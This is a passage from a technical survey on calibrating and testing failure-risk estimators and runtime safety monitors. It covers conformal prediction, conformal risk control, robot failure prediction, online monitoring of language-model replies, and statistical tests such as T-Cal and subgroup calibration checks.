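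Combining the confidences is harder. When a proof requires two assumptions, the simplest method is to multiply their confidences, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This is exact if the assumptions are independent. If a common cause tends to break both at once, both hold in up to 80% of cases, and 0.72 is conservative. If they never fail together, both hold in only 70% of cases, and 0.72 is too high. Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. That is true when either assumption is enough, as with two redundant sensors, but the opposite is true when the proof requires both, as in their experiments.

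Their guarantee for the product is also loose. If both monitors are perfectly calibrated, a combined confidence of x guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least x². This lower bound is 0.81 for a confidence of 0.9 and 0.25 for a confidence of 0.5.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. An underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the vehicle stayed safe in 6%, so the second condition held reasonably well.

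The researchers calibrated each monitor twice with Platt scaling. The neutral version weights overconfidence and underconfidence equally, while the cautious version gives overconfidence four times the weight. They also tried combining the outputs with logistic regression, which requires data on all the monitors and assumptions together. The last column of the table gives the largest understatement of risk in any bin. A negative value means the estimates were conservative in every bin.

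| System | Combination | Calibration | ECE | Largest understatement of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Product | Neutral | 0.129 | 0.180 |
| Car | Product | Cautious | 0.223 | 0.176 |
| Car | Logistic regression | Neutral | 0.129 | −0.018 |
| Car | Logistic regression | Cautious | 0.276 | −0.237 |
| Underwater vehicle | Product | Neutral | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Underwater vehicle | Product | Cautious | 0.310 | −0.080 |
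| Underwater vehicle | Logistic regression | Neutral | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Underwater vehicle | Logistic regression | Cautious | 0.258 | −0.048 |

For the underwater vehicle, cautious calibration made the product conservative but nearly tripled its ECE. For the car, it raised the ECE and barely reduced the largest understatement. Ruchkin and colleagues traced this to one of the car's monitors, which became more cautious on average but less so when its confidence was above 90%. Penalising overconfidence during fitting does not guarantee a conservative estimator, so the result has to be measured bin by bin.

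### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee without a model of the system or any assumption about the quality of the estimator. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) used it in an early monitor for systems with noisy, incomplete observations. A neural network predicts whether the system will reach an unsafe state within the prediction horizon. Conformal prediction then turns the network's output into a set of labels containing "safe", "unsafe", both or neither.

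The method gives each possible label a score of 1 minus the probability the network assigns it, so an implausible label has a high score. It also computes the score of the correct label for every case in a calibration set. With 99 calibration cases and a permitted error rate of 5%, the method keeps a label in the prediction set for a new case if at least five calibration cases scored at least as high. For example, if the network gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3, the label's score is 0.7. If eight calibration cases scored 0.7 or more, "unsafe" stays in the prediction set even though the network gives "safe" a higher probability.

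If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The method drops the correct label only if that score is among the top five, which happens 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the network is bad, but the method then outputs both labels more often.

In the experiments, the sets contained the correct label about as often as intended. With a 95% target, the network that worked directly from the observations had coverage of 95.1% on a model of a spiking neuron and 96.4% on a model of three water tanks. Cairoli and colleagues also used the scores to reject doubtful predictions. The version that first reconstructed the system's states rejected about 9% of predictions on average and caught nearly all the errors on most benchmarks.

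The 95% covers both kinds of error together, so it is a poor guarantee against missed failures. If 5% of cases are unsafe, a monitor that always outputs "safe" is right 95% of the time and misses every failure. The method also needs *exchangeable* cases, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive moments in one run are not exchangeable, but Cairoli and colleagues found that on such data the sets still contained the correct label about as often as intended.

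### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* extends the idea from wrong labels to any loss between 0 and 1 that does not increase as the system becomes more cautious. Engineers measure the loss on n calibration cases at each level of caution and choose the least cautious level that satisfies

(sum of losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted average loss. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, the sum of losses plus 1 can be at most 0.05 × 101 = 5.05, so the losses may add up to at most 4.05.

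The added 1 stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown. Imagine an engineer who knew all 101 losses and chose the least cautious level at which their average was at most 0.05. Each of the 101 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss would be at most 0.05. The actual rule sets the unknown loss to its highest possible value, so it never chooses a less cautious level than this engineer would.

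In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) applied the rule to simulated walking robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. For each mission, a planner chooses one of three routes or declines. A route counts as feasible if the robot succeeded in both recorded trials on every section of it. A robot's loss is the share of its missions on which the planner chooses an infeasible route, so declining adds no loss. With 100 calibration robots and a loss limit of 5%, planners that predicted each route's outcome declined 7–8% of missions on a four-legged robot, while a planner that had learned only which route to prefer declined about 32%. On a humanoid robot, the figures were 35–36% and 57%.

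The limit applies to all missions, including those the planner declines, and Iqbal and Kumar state that it does not apply to accepted missions alone. If a planner declines 57% of missions and chooses an infeasible route on 5% of all missions, then 5/43 of the missions it accepts, or nearly 12%, use an infeasible route. The limit also does not bound falls or failed missions.

### Which error each monitor bounds

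For an alarm, the loss can be 1 for a missed failure and 0 for a detected one, averaged over failures only, so the calibration cases must all be failures. Even if the alarm detects all n of them, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so a 5% limit on the miss rate takes at least 19 failures and a 0.1% limit takes at least 999. Bounding the false alarm rate requires only successful runs, which are much easier to collect.

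*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) takes the easier option of bounding an error rate. Its system, FIPER, monitors robots that have learned tasks from demonstrations, measuring how unfamiliar the camera images are and how widely the robot's proposed actions vary. It predicts failure when both scores exceed their thresholds over a short period. The researchers set the thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, because deliberately causing failures can damage the robot and its surroundings.

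Their theorem limits the probability of a false alarm during a successful run under familiar conditions. It does not limit missed failures, and Römer and colleagues say that a limit of that kind would require failure data. The theorem covers two of the three kinds of threshold that they tested, but their main results use the third. The table gives averages over five tasks:

| Threshold | Covered by the theorem | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm |
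|---|---|---|---|
| Band around the average score over time | Yes | 72% | 84% |
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 87% |
| Separate quantile at each time step | No | 91% | 65% |

The threshold with the best detection rate raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs, although the researchers had set it for rates between 1% and 10%. A separate quantile at each step limits the false-alarm rate at that step, but not over a run of many steps. Even the thresholds covered by the theorem raised false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs. These rates do not contradict it, because the test included successful runs under unfamiliar conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The calibration sets were also small. With 10 successful runs, a conformal threshold cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%, unless it never raises an alarm.

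In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that lets the developer choose whether to bound false alarms or missed detections. A separate model scores the safety of a language model's reply as it is written, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using safe calibration replies to limit false alarms, or unsafe ones to limit missed detections.

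Most of the experiments bound the false alarm rate. The average rate stayed within the limit, both for wrong answers to mathematics problems and for harmful replies. The share of unsafe replies the monitor caught depended on the scoring model. It caught nearly all of them on a dataset with a scoring model trained specifically for it, but less than 80% on a set of conversations scored by the general-purpose Llama Guard. On the mathematics problems, with false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong answers using a dedicated scoring model and about half using the language model's own token probabilities. When Schirmer and colleagues instead bounded the rate of missed detections on the same problems, it also stayed within the limit, but a strict limit led to many false alarms. Bounding one type of error does not make a weak signal more informative, because the monitor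 then makes more errors of the other type.

### The objection to averages

A bounded error rate is an average over cases, so it does not guarantee that any single reported risk is correct. Suppose 90% of failures happen in clear weather, where an alarm misses 1% of them, and 10% happen in fog, where it misses 40%. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, so the alarm meets a 5% limit despite missing 40% of failures in fog. The limit also does not ensure that an estimate of 0.3 means a 30% chance of failure. Squaring every estimate and the threshold would change 0.3 to 0.09 but leave every alarm, and therefore the miss rate, the same.

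The usual guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 100 failures and a limit of 5%, the rule allows four misses, and the average miss rate on new failures over many calibration sets is 5/101, just under the limit. But about 44% of calibration sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%. Iqbal and Kumar acknowledge that this applies to their own limit, and in one of their tests the rate of infeasible choices reached 5.8%.

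Schirmer and colleagues partly address this by requiring the true error rate to stay within the limit for, say, 90% of calibration sets. In the example with 100 failures, an exact calculation would then allow only one miss instead of four, so the alarm has to be more cautious. The guarantee no longer averages over calibration sets, but it still averages over cases, so the alarm could still do badly in fog.

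Supporters of this approach can also reply that they never promised a correct probability for each case. Iqbal and Kumar describe their guarantee as an average and compare planners by how many missions each planner keeps at the same limit. That standard is reasonable for an operator who runs many similar missions and responds to every alarm in the same way. It is not enough for someone deciding whether a particular landing is worth the risk, or for someone whose losses differ between cases, because those decisions depend on the probability itself.

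Engineers can protect against the fog problem by setting a separate threshold for foggy landings. But they would have to know in advance that fog matters, and a 5% limit on missed failures would require at least 19 recorded failures in fog.

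## When held-out outcomes can reveal miscalibration

Checking predicted probabilities requires recorded failures, as does bounding an alarm's miss rate. Suppose an estimator assigns a risk of 0.1 to each of 20 independent episodes whose true risk is 0.2. On average, four will fail instead of the predicted two. But in about a fifth of such samples, two or fewer fail, so the point in the reliability diagram lies on or below the diagonal and the estimator appears accurate or too cautious.

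### The check as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test quantifies this uncertainty. The engineer works out which results would be unlikely if the estimator were calibrated, and reports miscalibration if one of them occurs. The engineer sets the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of reporting miscalibration when the estimator is calibrated, in advance, usually at 5%. The test can also miss miscalibration, and its *power* is the probability of detecting miscalibration of a given size.

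If a risk estimate of 0.1 is right, the probability of four or more failures in 20 episodes is 13%, and the probability of five or more is 4.3%. Rejecting the estimate at the 5% level therefore requires at least five failures. If the true risk is 0.2, double the estimate, that many failures occur in only 37% of samples. With 100 episodes, rejection requires at least 16 failures, which occur in 87% of samples when the true risk is 0.2.

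A test's power determines how strongly a pass supports the estimator's calibration. Suppose an engineer thinks before testing that the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2. A pass on 20 episodes lowers the probability that the risk is 0.2 from 50% to 40%, while a pass on 100 episodes lowers it to 12%, even though a reliability diagram looks equally clean in both cases.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, point out that failing to detect miscalibration does not establish calibration, but that a developer may keep using the model as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. This rule is reasonable for ranking images, but for a safety alarm it rewards developers who test on too little data. A test's ability to detect miscalibration depends on the number of failures, how smoothly the calibration error varies with the estimate, and how the test groups the cases.

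### How many failures a check needs

Suppose an estimator reports a risk of 0.001 and the true risk is 0.002. Let p₀ be the reported risk and p₁ the true one. By the normal approximation, the number of independent episodes needed for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The factor 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The two terms in the numerator are 0.0520 and 0.0376. Dividing their sum by 0.001 gives 89.6, and squaring that gives a sample size of about 8,000. For a reported risk of one in a million and a true risk of two in a million, the same formula gives about 8 million.

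In both cases the engineer expects 8 failures if the estimate is right and 16 if the risk is twice as high. The required number of failures depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two risks, and the required number of episodes follows from it:

| True risk compared with the estimate | Expected failures if the estimate is right | Episodes at an estimate of 0.001 | Episodes at an estimate of one in a million |
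|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 640 | 640,000 | 640 million |
| 50% higher | 29 | 29,000 | 29 million |
| Twice as high | 8 | 8,000 | 8 million |

The approximation slightly underestimates the number of episodes needed, because failures come in whole numbers. An exact test has about 73% power with 8,000 episodes and needs about 9,100 to reach 80%. These counts include only episodes that receive the estimate being tested. If one drive in ten gets an estimate near 0.001, the full record has to contain ten times as many drives.

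The ECE can make such errors look harmless because it measures the absolute gap between estimated and observed failure rates. *TCE*, by Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, compares an estimate of 0.49 for cases that fail 50% of the time with an estimate of 0.0001 for cases that fail 1% of the time. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.0099, so the ECE rates the second estimate as slightly better, although that estimate understates the risk a hundredfold. Equal-width bins add to the problem because nearly all estimates of a rare failure fall into the lowest bin, where the check does little more than compare the average estimate with the overall failure rate.

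Matsubara and colleagues propose a measure that runs a binomial test on each estimate, using the outcomes in its bin, and reports the percentage of estimates that the test rejects. In a bin of 1,000 cases, an estimate of 0.49 implies 490 failures, so observing 500 is well within normal variation. An estimate of 0.0001 implies 0.1 failures, so observing 10 is practically impossible. The measure distinguishes these two cases, which the ECE scores almost the same. But the test has little power in a bin with few cases, so it will reject few estimates there even if the error is large.

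### Records without a failure

Many safety records contain no failures. If the true risk is p, the probability of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. An engineer who observes no failures in n episodes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 3/n.

If 300 drives all receive a risk estimate of 0.001 and all end safely, the estimate differs from the observed frequency by only 0.001, but the upper limit on the risk is 0.01, ten times the estimate. Lowering that limit to 0.001 requires 3,000 drives without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million requires 3 million.

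Requiring this limit means the engineer has to rule out a higher risk, not merely fail to find one. This is strict, because a system whose true risk is exactly 0.001 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 drives without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its true risk would have to be about 0.00007, a thirteenth of that. Engineers can make the result depend less on luck by planning the test to allow some failures, but this takes more drives. With one failure, the limit is about 4.7/n, so showing a risk below 0.001 takes about 4,700 drives.

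### Many time steps, few episodes

These formulas require independent cases, and the time steps of one episode are not independent. In the earlier example of 100 laps of 500 steps each, there were ten crashes, and 250 steps, or 0.5% of the total, had an outcome of 1. If the steps were independent, the standard error of that frequency would be about 0.03 percentage points. But the number of crashes in 100 laps has a standard deviation of 3, and each crash adds 25 steps with an outcome of 1, so the real standard error is 0.15 percentage points.

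The *effective sample size* is the number of independent steps that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = number of steps / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of steps per episode and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two steps from the same episode. In this example ρ is only 0.043, but with 500 steps per lap it reduces 50,000 steps to about 2,200. The correlation can be much higher among steps with similar estimates. If the estimator gives a risk of 0.9 to the last 25 steps before each crash and to no others, those 250 steps contain about as much information as ten independent cases.

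Ignoring the correlation between steps makes a test unreliable as well as weak. Suppose the estimates are right and imply an average of ten crashes in 100 laps. A test that treated the steps as independent would indicate that the estimates were too low whenever at least 12 laps ended in a crash. This would happen by chance 30% of the time, although the engineer intended a false-alarm rate of 5%.

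Engineers can avoid this by using one randomly chosen step from each episode, or by estimating chance variation from repeated samples of whole episodes. The tests below all assume independent cases, so they need the same precaution.

### Why binned ECE is too high

Even with independent cases, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated estimator is above zero. In a bin of 100 episodes where the estimated and true risks are both 0.1, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.03. It will usually be a little above or below 0.1, and a gap in either direction adds to the ECE. The average gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.024.

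The bias can account for much of a reported ECE. Zhong and colleagues' collision estimator had an ECE of 0.052 on 1,000 examples, but even a perfectly calibrated estimator could have an average ECE of up to about 0.03 on those examples.

Fewer, wider bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors. If the estimates are too high in the lower half of a bin and too low in the upper half, the errors may cancel. The choice of bins therefore determines which errors the check can find, and a fixed number such as 15 has no special justification.

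### How T-Cal corrects the bias

T-Cal, the test that Lee and colleagues developed, uses squared gaps, because these have a simple correction. Let d be the outcome minus the estimate for one case. For a bin with N cases, the test computes

corrected squared gap = (mean of d)² − (1/N²) × Σ d²

and then averages over the bins, weighted by their share of the cases.

When multiplied out, the squared mean contains the product of d for every pair of cases in the bin, plus the square of each case's own d. If the estimator is calibrated and the cases are independent, the products of different cases average zero. The squares are always positive, so they bias the result upward, and the second term removes this bias by subtracting exactly those squares. In the early example of 200 episodes, half with an estimate of 0.1 and half with 0.4, the correction lowers the average from 0.00625 to 0.0047.

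A bin with a single case contributes zero because the two terms are equal. As with restarts, the correction requires repetitions, so T-Cal treats cases with similar estimates as if they were repetitions of the same situation.

Lee and colleagues recommend drawing artificial outcomes from the estimates to decide whether a test statistic is large enough to report. If a case has an estimate of 0.1, its artificial outcome is a failure with probability 0.1. The estimator is calibrated for these outcomes by construction, so repeating the draw many times shows how large the statistic becomes by chance. The test reports miscalibration if the statistic for the real outcomes exceeds 95% of the values for the artificial ones.

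The correction can change how estimators rank as well as the scale of the result. Lee and colleagues construct a miscalibrated estimator whose uncorrected statistic is lower on average than that of a calibrated one. The true risks are closer to 0 or 1 than its estimates, so the outcomes vary less and the bias is smaller.

### The smoothness assumption

Treating neighbouring cases as repetitions works only if the calibration error changes gradually with the estimate. Lee and colleagues express this with a smoothness parameter s. For s = 1, the errors at two estimates differ by at most a constant times the distance between the estimates. The larger s is, the more smoothly the error must vary.

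For yes-or-no outcomes, the best number of bins grows as n^(2/(4s+1)), and the smallest ECE that the test can reliably detect shrinks as n^(−2s/(4s+1)). Lee and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this rate. The table shows what it implies for three degrees of smoothness:

| Smoothness s | Bins for 10,000 cases | Increase in cases needed to detect an error half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 464 | 8 times |
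| 1 | 39 | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 7 | 4.8 times |

The rate describes how the detectable error shrinks but not its size, because it leaves out a constant that depends on the smoothness and on the error rates chosen for the test. Developers usually don't know s either, so an adaptive version of the test tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins. It divides the permitted false-alarm rate among them, which makes the test only slightly less sensitive.

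The proof of the test's power also assumes that the estimates are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. This assumption poorly fits an estimator for rare failures, which gives nearly every case a risk close to zero. The limit on false alarms holds without the assumption, so a report of miscalibration remains valid, but a pass is harder to interpret.

Lee and colleagues applied their tests to image classifiers, treating the classifier's confidence as an estimate of the probability that its answer is right. They fitted several corrections on 10,000 images and tested the results on another 40,000. These are the results for one network, DenseNet 161:

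| Correction | ECE | Miscalibration reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | Yes |
| Platt scaling | 1.58% | Yes |
| Polynomial scaling | 0.62% | No |
| Isotonic regression | 0.63% | Yes |
| Histogram binning | 0.46% | Yes |

The two corrections with almost identical ECEs had opposite test results, and the correction with the lowest ECE failed. Histogram binning produces only a few distinct values, so each value needed its own binomial test, but the first four rows all report T-Cal results. With 40,000 cases, a test can also detect errors too small to affect any decision. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer polynomial scaling over histogram binning in practice.

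### Errors that no test can find

If the calibration error can change arbitrarily fast with the estimate, no number of held-out cases is enough to detect miscalibration reliably. Lee and colleagues prove this for error curves that are continuous but otherwise unrestricted. For any test, there are estimators with an ECE of at least 0.1 whose miscalibration it detects no more than about 5% of the time. A test that ignored the data and reported miscalibration at random 5% of the time would do as well.

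For example, an estimator's output could be 0.1 too high for estimates between 0.300000 and 0.300001, 0.1 too low for those between 0.300001 and 0.300002, and so on. With 10,000 episodes, almost every interval would contain at most one outcome, which cannot show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Any wider bin would mix intervals whose errors cancel. More episodes would help detect this estimator's errors, but another estimator's errors could alternate over intervals a thousand times narrower.

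Lee and colleagues give a rough argument that neural networks usually have smooth error curves. They expect this smoothness assumption to fail badly for decision trees and random forests trained on data with discrete features. They also warn that larger and more flexible models may have more irregular errors.

Developers can remove the problem by rounding the estimates to a limited set of values before the system uses them. Many cases then share exactly the same estimate, so an ordinary binomial test applies to each value. In a related result cited by Lee and colleagues, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas proved in 2020 that a method can guarantee perfect calibration in the limit only if its estimates take a countable number of values.

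### A measure that ignores rapid oscillations

*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) avoids the smoothness assumption by testing a *distance to calibration*, which is the smallest average amount by which the estimates would have to change to become calibrated. For the oscillating estimator, moving every estimate by about a millionth merges the cases with opposite errors, so its distance to calibration is about a millionth, although its ECE is 0.1.

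This seems the better measure for alarm thresholds. Just above a threshold of 0.3, half the estimates are too high and half are too low, so the cases in that group fail about as often as estimated. Each estimate is still off by 0.1, but this hardly affects an operator who acts only on the threshold.

With n cases, a test can distinguish a calibrated estimator from one whose distance from calibration is about n^(−1/2), and no test can do fundamentally better. Detecting an error half as large therefore takes four times as many cases. Hu and colleagues prove that for several common versions of the ECE, including binned ones, the number of cases needed grows at least as fast as the error to the power −2.5, apart from logarithmic factors. Detecting an error half as large then raises this minimum by a factor of 5.7, the same factor as for T-Cal with s = 1.

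Their test computes a related quantity, the *smooth calibration error*:

largest value of |average of (outcome − estimate) × w(estimate)|

where w can be any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1 in either direction. The function w selects the range of estimates in which the errors add up most. Because it has to change gradually, it cannot follow rapid oscillations. No bins are needed.

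Finding the best w is an optimisation problem with one unknown for each of the n cases. General-purpose solvers take time that grows at least as fast as n². Hu and colleagues showed that only the constraints between neighbouring estimates matter, which turns the task into a minimum-cost flow problem on a simple network. Their algorithm solves it exactly in time proportional to n log² n. For a million cases, ignoring constants, this is a few hundred million steps instead of a trillion.

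A test based on the smooth error can also tolerate slight miscalibration. The rejection threshold has to be at least four times the acceptance threshold, so the test could accept estimators within 0.01 of calibration and reject those beyond 0.04. A slower algorithm works when the thresholds are closer together.

Speed helps engineers who check millions of simulated episodes, but it does not reduce the number of failures they need. The distance to calibration is also an absolute measure, like the ECE. An estimator that always reports 0.001 when the risk is 0.002 has a distance of 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.01 would allow this error and much worse ones.

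### Errors that cancel within a group

T-Cal and the smooth calibration error use only estimates and outcomes, so neither can detect errors that cancel among cases with the same estimate. Suppose an estimator gives 0.05 to equal numbers of day and night drives, and the true risks are 0.02 by day and 0.08 by night. In the long run, 5% of these drives fail, so the estimator meets the definition of calibration and more data would not reveal the errors to either method.

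By the sample-size formula, an engineer who thinks of testing night drives separately needs about 380 of them to detect the error with 80% power. But the engineer may not know which distinction matters, and testing many of them increases the number of false alarms. With 20 independent subgroups and a false-alarm rate of 5% for each, a perfect estimator would fail at least one test 64% of the time. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per subgroup keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5% but raises the requirement to about 780 night drives. Testing every combination of features soon becomes unmanageable, since 20 yes-or-no features define more than a million combinations.

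Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, avoid listing subgroups in advance by letting a model look for them. Their test asks only whether a badly calibrated subgroup exists, which takes less data than identifying or correcting every such group. To look for understated risks, it works as follows:

1. Divide the held-out cases into two parts.
2. On the first part, train several models to predict the outcome minus the estimate from the features of each case, such as time of day, weather and speed.
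3. Sort the cases in the second part by this predicted error, starting with the largest understatement of risk.
4. Go through the sorted cases and add up the actual errors beyond a chosen tolerance, weighting each by its predicted error.
5. Report miscalibration if the highest total reached along the way, over all the models, is larger than chance would explain.

If the models have learned that night drives are riskier, those drives come first and the total rises until they run out. With 500 night drives in the second part and no tolerance, the estimates imply 25 failures, while 40 occur on average. The excess of 15 is about three times the standard deviation from chance, which is 4.9. A tolerance of 0.01 raises the number of failures allowed to 30, which reduces the excess to 10, about twice the standard deviation.

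The limit for chance comes from artificial outcomes, as in T-Cal, but with each risk set to the estimate plus the tolerance. This controls the false-alarm rate for any number of cases, even if the models are bad, which only reduces the power because bad models put the wrong cases first. Feng and colleagues also developed a version that rotates the roles of the parts so that every case contributes to the test, but its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for large samples.

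They compared this version with five other tests on simulated data with ten features, in which the risk followed a different formula in one region. This version had the highest power in every setting. Tests that grouped cases only by the estimate had the lowest. The type of model used in the search also mattered, which is a good reason to include several types. Random forests were good at finding the errors of a logistic regression but poor at finding those of another random forest, which had already extracted the patterns that such models detect easily.

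Feng and colleagues then tested two models built on real data. One predicted whether patients would return to a hospital within 30 days, and overstated the risk for what appeared to be a small subgroup. After the predicted risk, the most useful feature for finding the errors was the number of contacts a patient had with the hospital. The other estimated whether online comments were toxic, and understated the risk widely. Its most useful feature for finding the errors, after the predicted risk, was whether a comment related to black identities.

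Both tests used a tolerance of 0.05, which would be far too large for rare failures. A subgroup with a true risk of 0.04 and an estimated risk of 0.001 would pass. A much smaller tolerance can work only if the subgroup contains enough failures to reveal the error.

Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, use a fixed grid to search for miscalibrated subgroups. Their test ranks the cases by two features, divides them into six groups along each, and records how far the outcomes depart from the predictions in each of the 36 cells. A small neural network trained on simulated errors then scores the pattern. In a study of 8,873 hospital patients, the grid showed that both low and high blood pressure raised the risk of death, a pattern that did not appear in a standard calibration curve. Like any grid-based test, it cannot detect errors that cancel out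 within every cell.

A subgroup test can only use recorded features. If the log does not include the time of day or anything related to it, no analysis of the log can separate day from night. If the estimator lacks this information too, 0.05 is the best estimate it can give. A test that uses features unavailable to the estimator may therefore show that the estimator needs another sensor rather than better training.

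### One outcome for each situation

Dividing cases into ever smaller groups eventually leaves one case in each. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues note in *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (2026) that image or text data usually contain only one outcome per input, which gives only partial information about that input's expected loss.

Suppose there are two fleets in which no situation ever occurs twice. In the first, every drive has a 0.05 risk of failure. In the second, 5% of situations always end in failure and the rest never do, but no pattern in the recorded features identifies the dangerous ones. Both fleets produce the same kind of record, with failures spread randomly over 5% of the drives, so no test on the records can distinguish the fleets. Yet an estimate of 0.05 is exactly right for every drive in the first fleet and wrong for every drive in the second.

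The same difficulty limits conformal prediction. Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Foygel Barber and colleagues that no non-trivial method can guarantee its coverage rate for every individual case. They argue that their test does not contradict this result, because it checks for evidence against the assumption that the estimator is calibrated. Such a test can show that an estimator is wrong for some group, but passing it does not prove that the estimator is right for every individual case.

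### Tests scored against a known risk

Researchers cannot use real records to measure how often a test misses miscalibration, because they don't know the true risks. Ebrahim measured this with a simulation in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (October 2026). The simulation generated artificial patients from formulas that gave each one a known probability of an event such as death. The study mainly compared logistic regression with neural networks that predict from a table of past patients without further training. But Ebrahim also applied 11 goodness-of-fit tests to the predictions and compared the results with the true calibration error, which is the average distance between the predictions and a smoothed curve of the true risk.

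The tests had accurate false-alarm rates. They flagged miscalibration between 4.5% and 5.9% of the time when outcomes were drawn from the neural networks' own predictions, which made those predictions calibrated by construction. Overly cautious thresholds therefore did not cause the tests' low power.

When the true calibration error was 0.01, the best tests that used only predictions and outcomes detected it about 40% of the time. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed events in ten risk groups, detected it 35% of the time. A test that also used the patients' characteristics detected it 56% of the time, which supports using more than the risk estimate to check calibration. When the error was 0.05, the best tests based only on predictions and outcomes detected it about 98% of the time, but a test that compared only the total numbers of observed and expected events missed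 it a third of the time.

These rates are averages over different models, event rates and numbers of test patients, so they don't give a test's power in any particular study. An error of 0.01 is much more serious when 3% of patients have the event than when 30% do. The full test sets were sized for at least 100 expected events, which required 3,334 patients at an event rate of 3%. For a failure with a probability of 0.001, 100 expected events would require 100,000 episodes. Ebrahim also developed some of the tests, including one of the best performers, although two established methods did equally well.

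Engineers can estimate the power of their own check in a similar way, without knowing the true risks. They take the estimates from the planned test set, double each one, draw artificial outcomes from the doubled risks and run the check. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often the check would detect that every risk was twice as high as reported. They can do the same for an error that affects only night drives.

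The simulation also showed how much training data a model needs to become calibrated. Ebrahim counted a model as meeting a basic standard if its average predicted risk was close to the true average and its predictions were neither too extreme nor too moderate. When trained on 3,000 patients, logistic regression and two of the three neural networks met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, but in only 35% to 50% at a rate of 3%.

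Recalibration needs enough events too. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, fitting a two-parameter correction on 100 patients, or about ten events, raised a network's average error from 0.015 to 0.035. Even when fitted on 500 patients, the correction made models worse if they had already been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population.

Finally, Ebrahim evaluated a rule that many developers might follow. If a first test detected miscalibration, the rule recalibrated the model on 500 patients, and if a second test still detected miscalibration, it raised a flag. Between 86% and 88% of the flagged models did have too large an error. But only about half of the models that failed the first test and passed the second were adequately calibrated, so Ebrahim concludes that the absence of a flag should not reassure developers.

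## When the reference model is itself wrong

When there are too few recorded failures for these tests, engineers can compare the estimates with a reference model instead. But the comparison measures only how far an estimate is from the reference, and the reference may be wrong too.

### What a gap proves

Let q be the estimate for a situation, r the probability from the reference model and p the true risk. Since q − p is the sum of q − r and r − p,

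|q − p| ≤ |q − r| + |r − p|

The estimator's error is at most its gap to the reference plus the reference's own error. Engineers can measure the gap, but they need other evidence to limit the reference's error. If they obtain the reference by restarting a simulation, the observed fraction of failures, c, also differs from r by chance. Suppose the reference's error is at most B and the sampling error at most s. Then

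|q − c| − (B + s) ≤ |q − p| ≤ |q − c| + (B + s)

If the measured gap is larger than B + s, the estimator is wrong by at least the excess. If the gap is smaller, it shows only that the estimator's error is at most the gap plus B + s. Both conclusions are only as certain as the limits B and s.

For example, suppose B is 0.03, s is 0.01, and the estimator outputs 0.02. If the reference is 0.10, the gap is 0.08 and the estimate is too low by 0.04 to 0.12. If the reference is 0.04, the estimate could be exactly right or off by up to 0.06. More restarts reduce s but don't change B.

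The worst case is when the estimator and the reference are wrong by the same amount, because comparing them then shows no error. If both put the risk of a failed landing at 0.02 and the true risk is 0.06, the gap is zero and the estimator passes. Of 1,000 such landings, about 60 will fail instead of the expected 20, and an alarm with a threshold of 0.05 won't go off for any of them because the estimate is only 0.02.

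### Shared errors

Such a match would be an unlikely coincidence if the estimator and the reference had unrelated errors. Let e be the estimator's error and d the reference's error. Over many situations,

mean of (q − r)² = mean of e² + mean of d² − 2 × mean of (e × d)

If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the last term is zero. With a typical error of 0.04 in each, the typical gap is 0.057, so a much smaller gap is good evidence that both are accurate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the typical gap is only 0.013, even though the typical error in each is still 0.04.

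An estimator trained on the same simulator that later checks it will have almost the same errors as the simulator. Training fits the estimator to the simulator's failure frequencies, so it learns to output 0.02 wherever the simulator fails 2% of the time. Better training brings its estimates closer to those frequencies, even where they are wrong. Testing on held-out simulated episodes does not reveal the errors, because those episodes contain them too.

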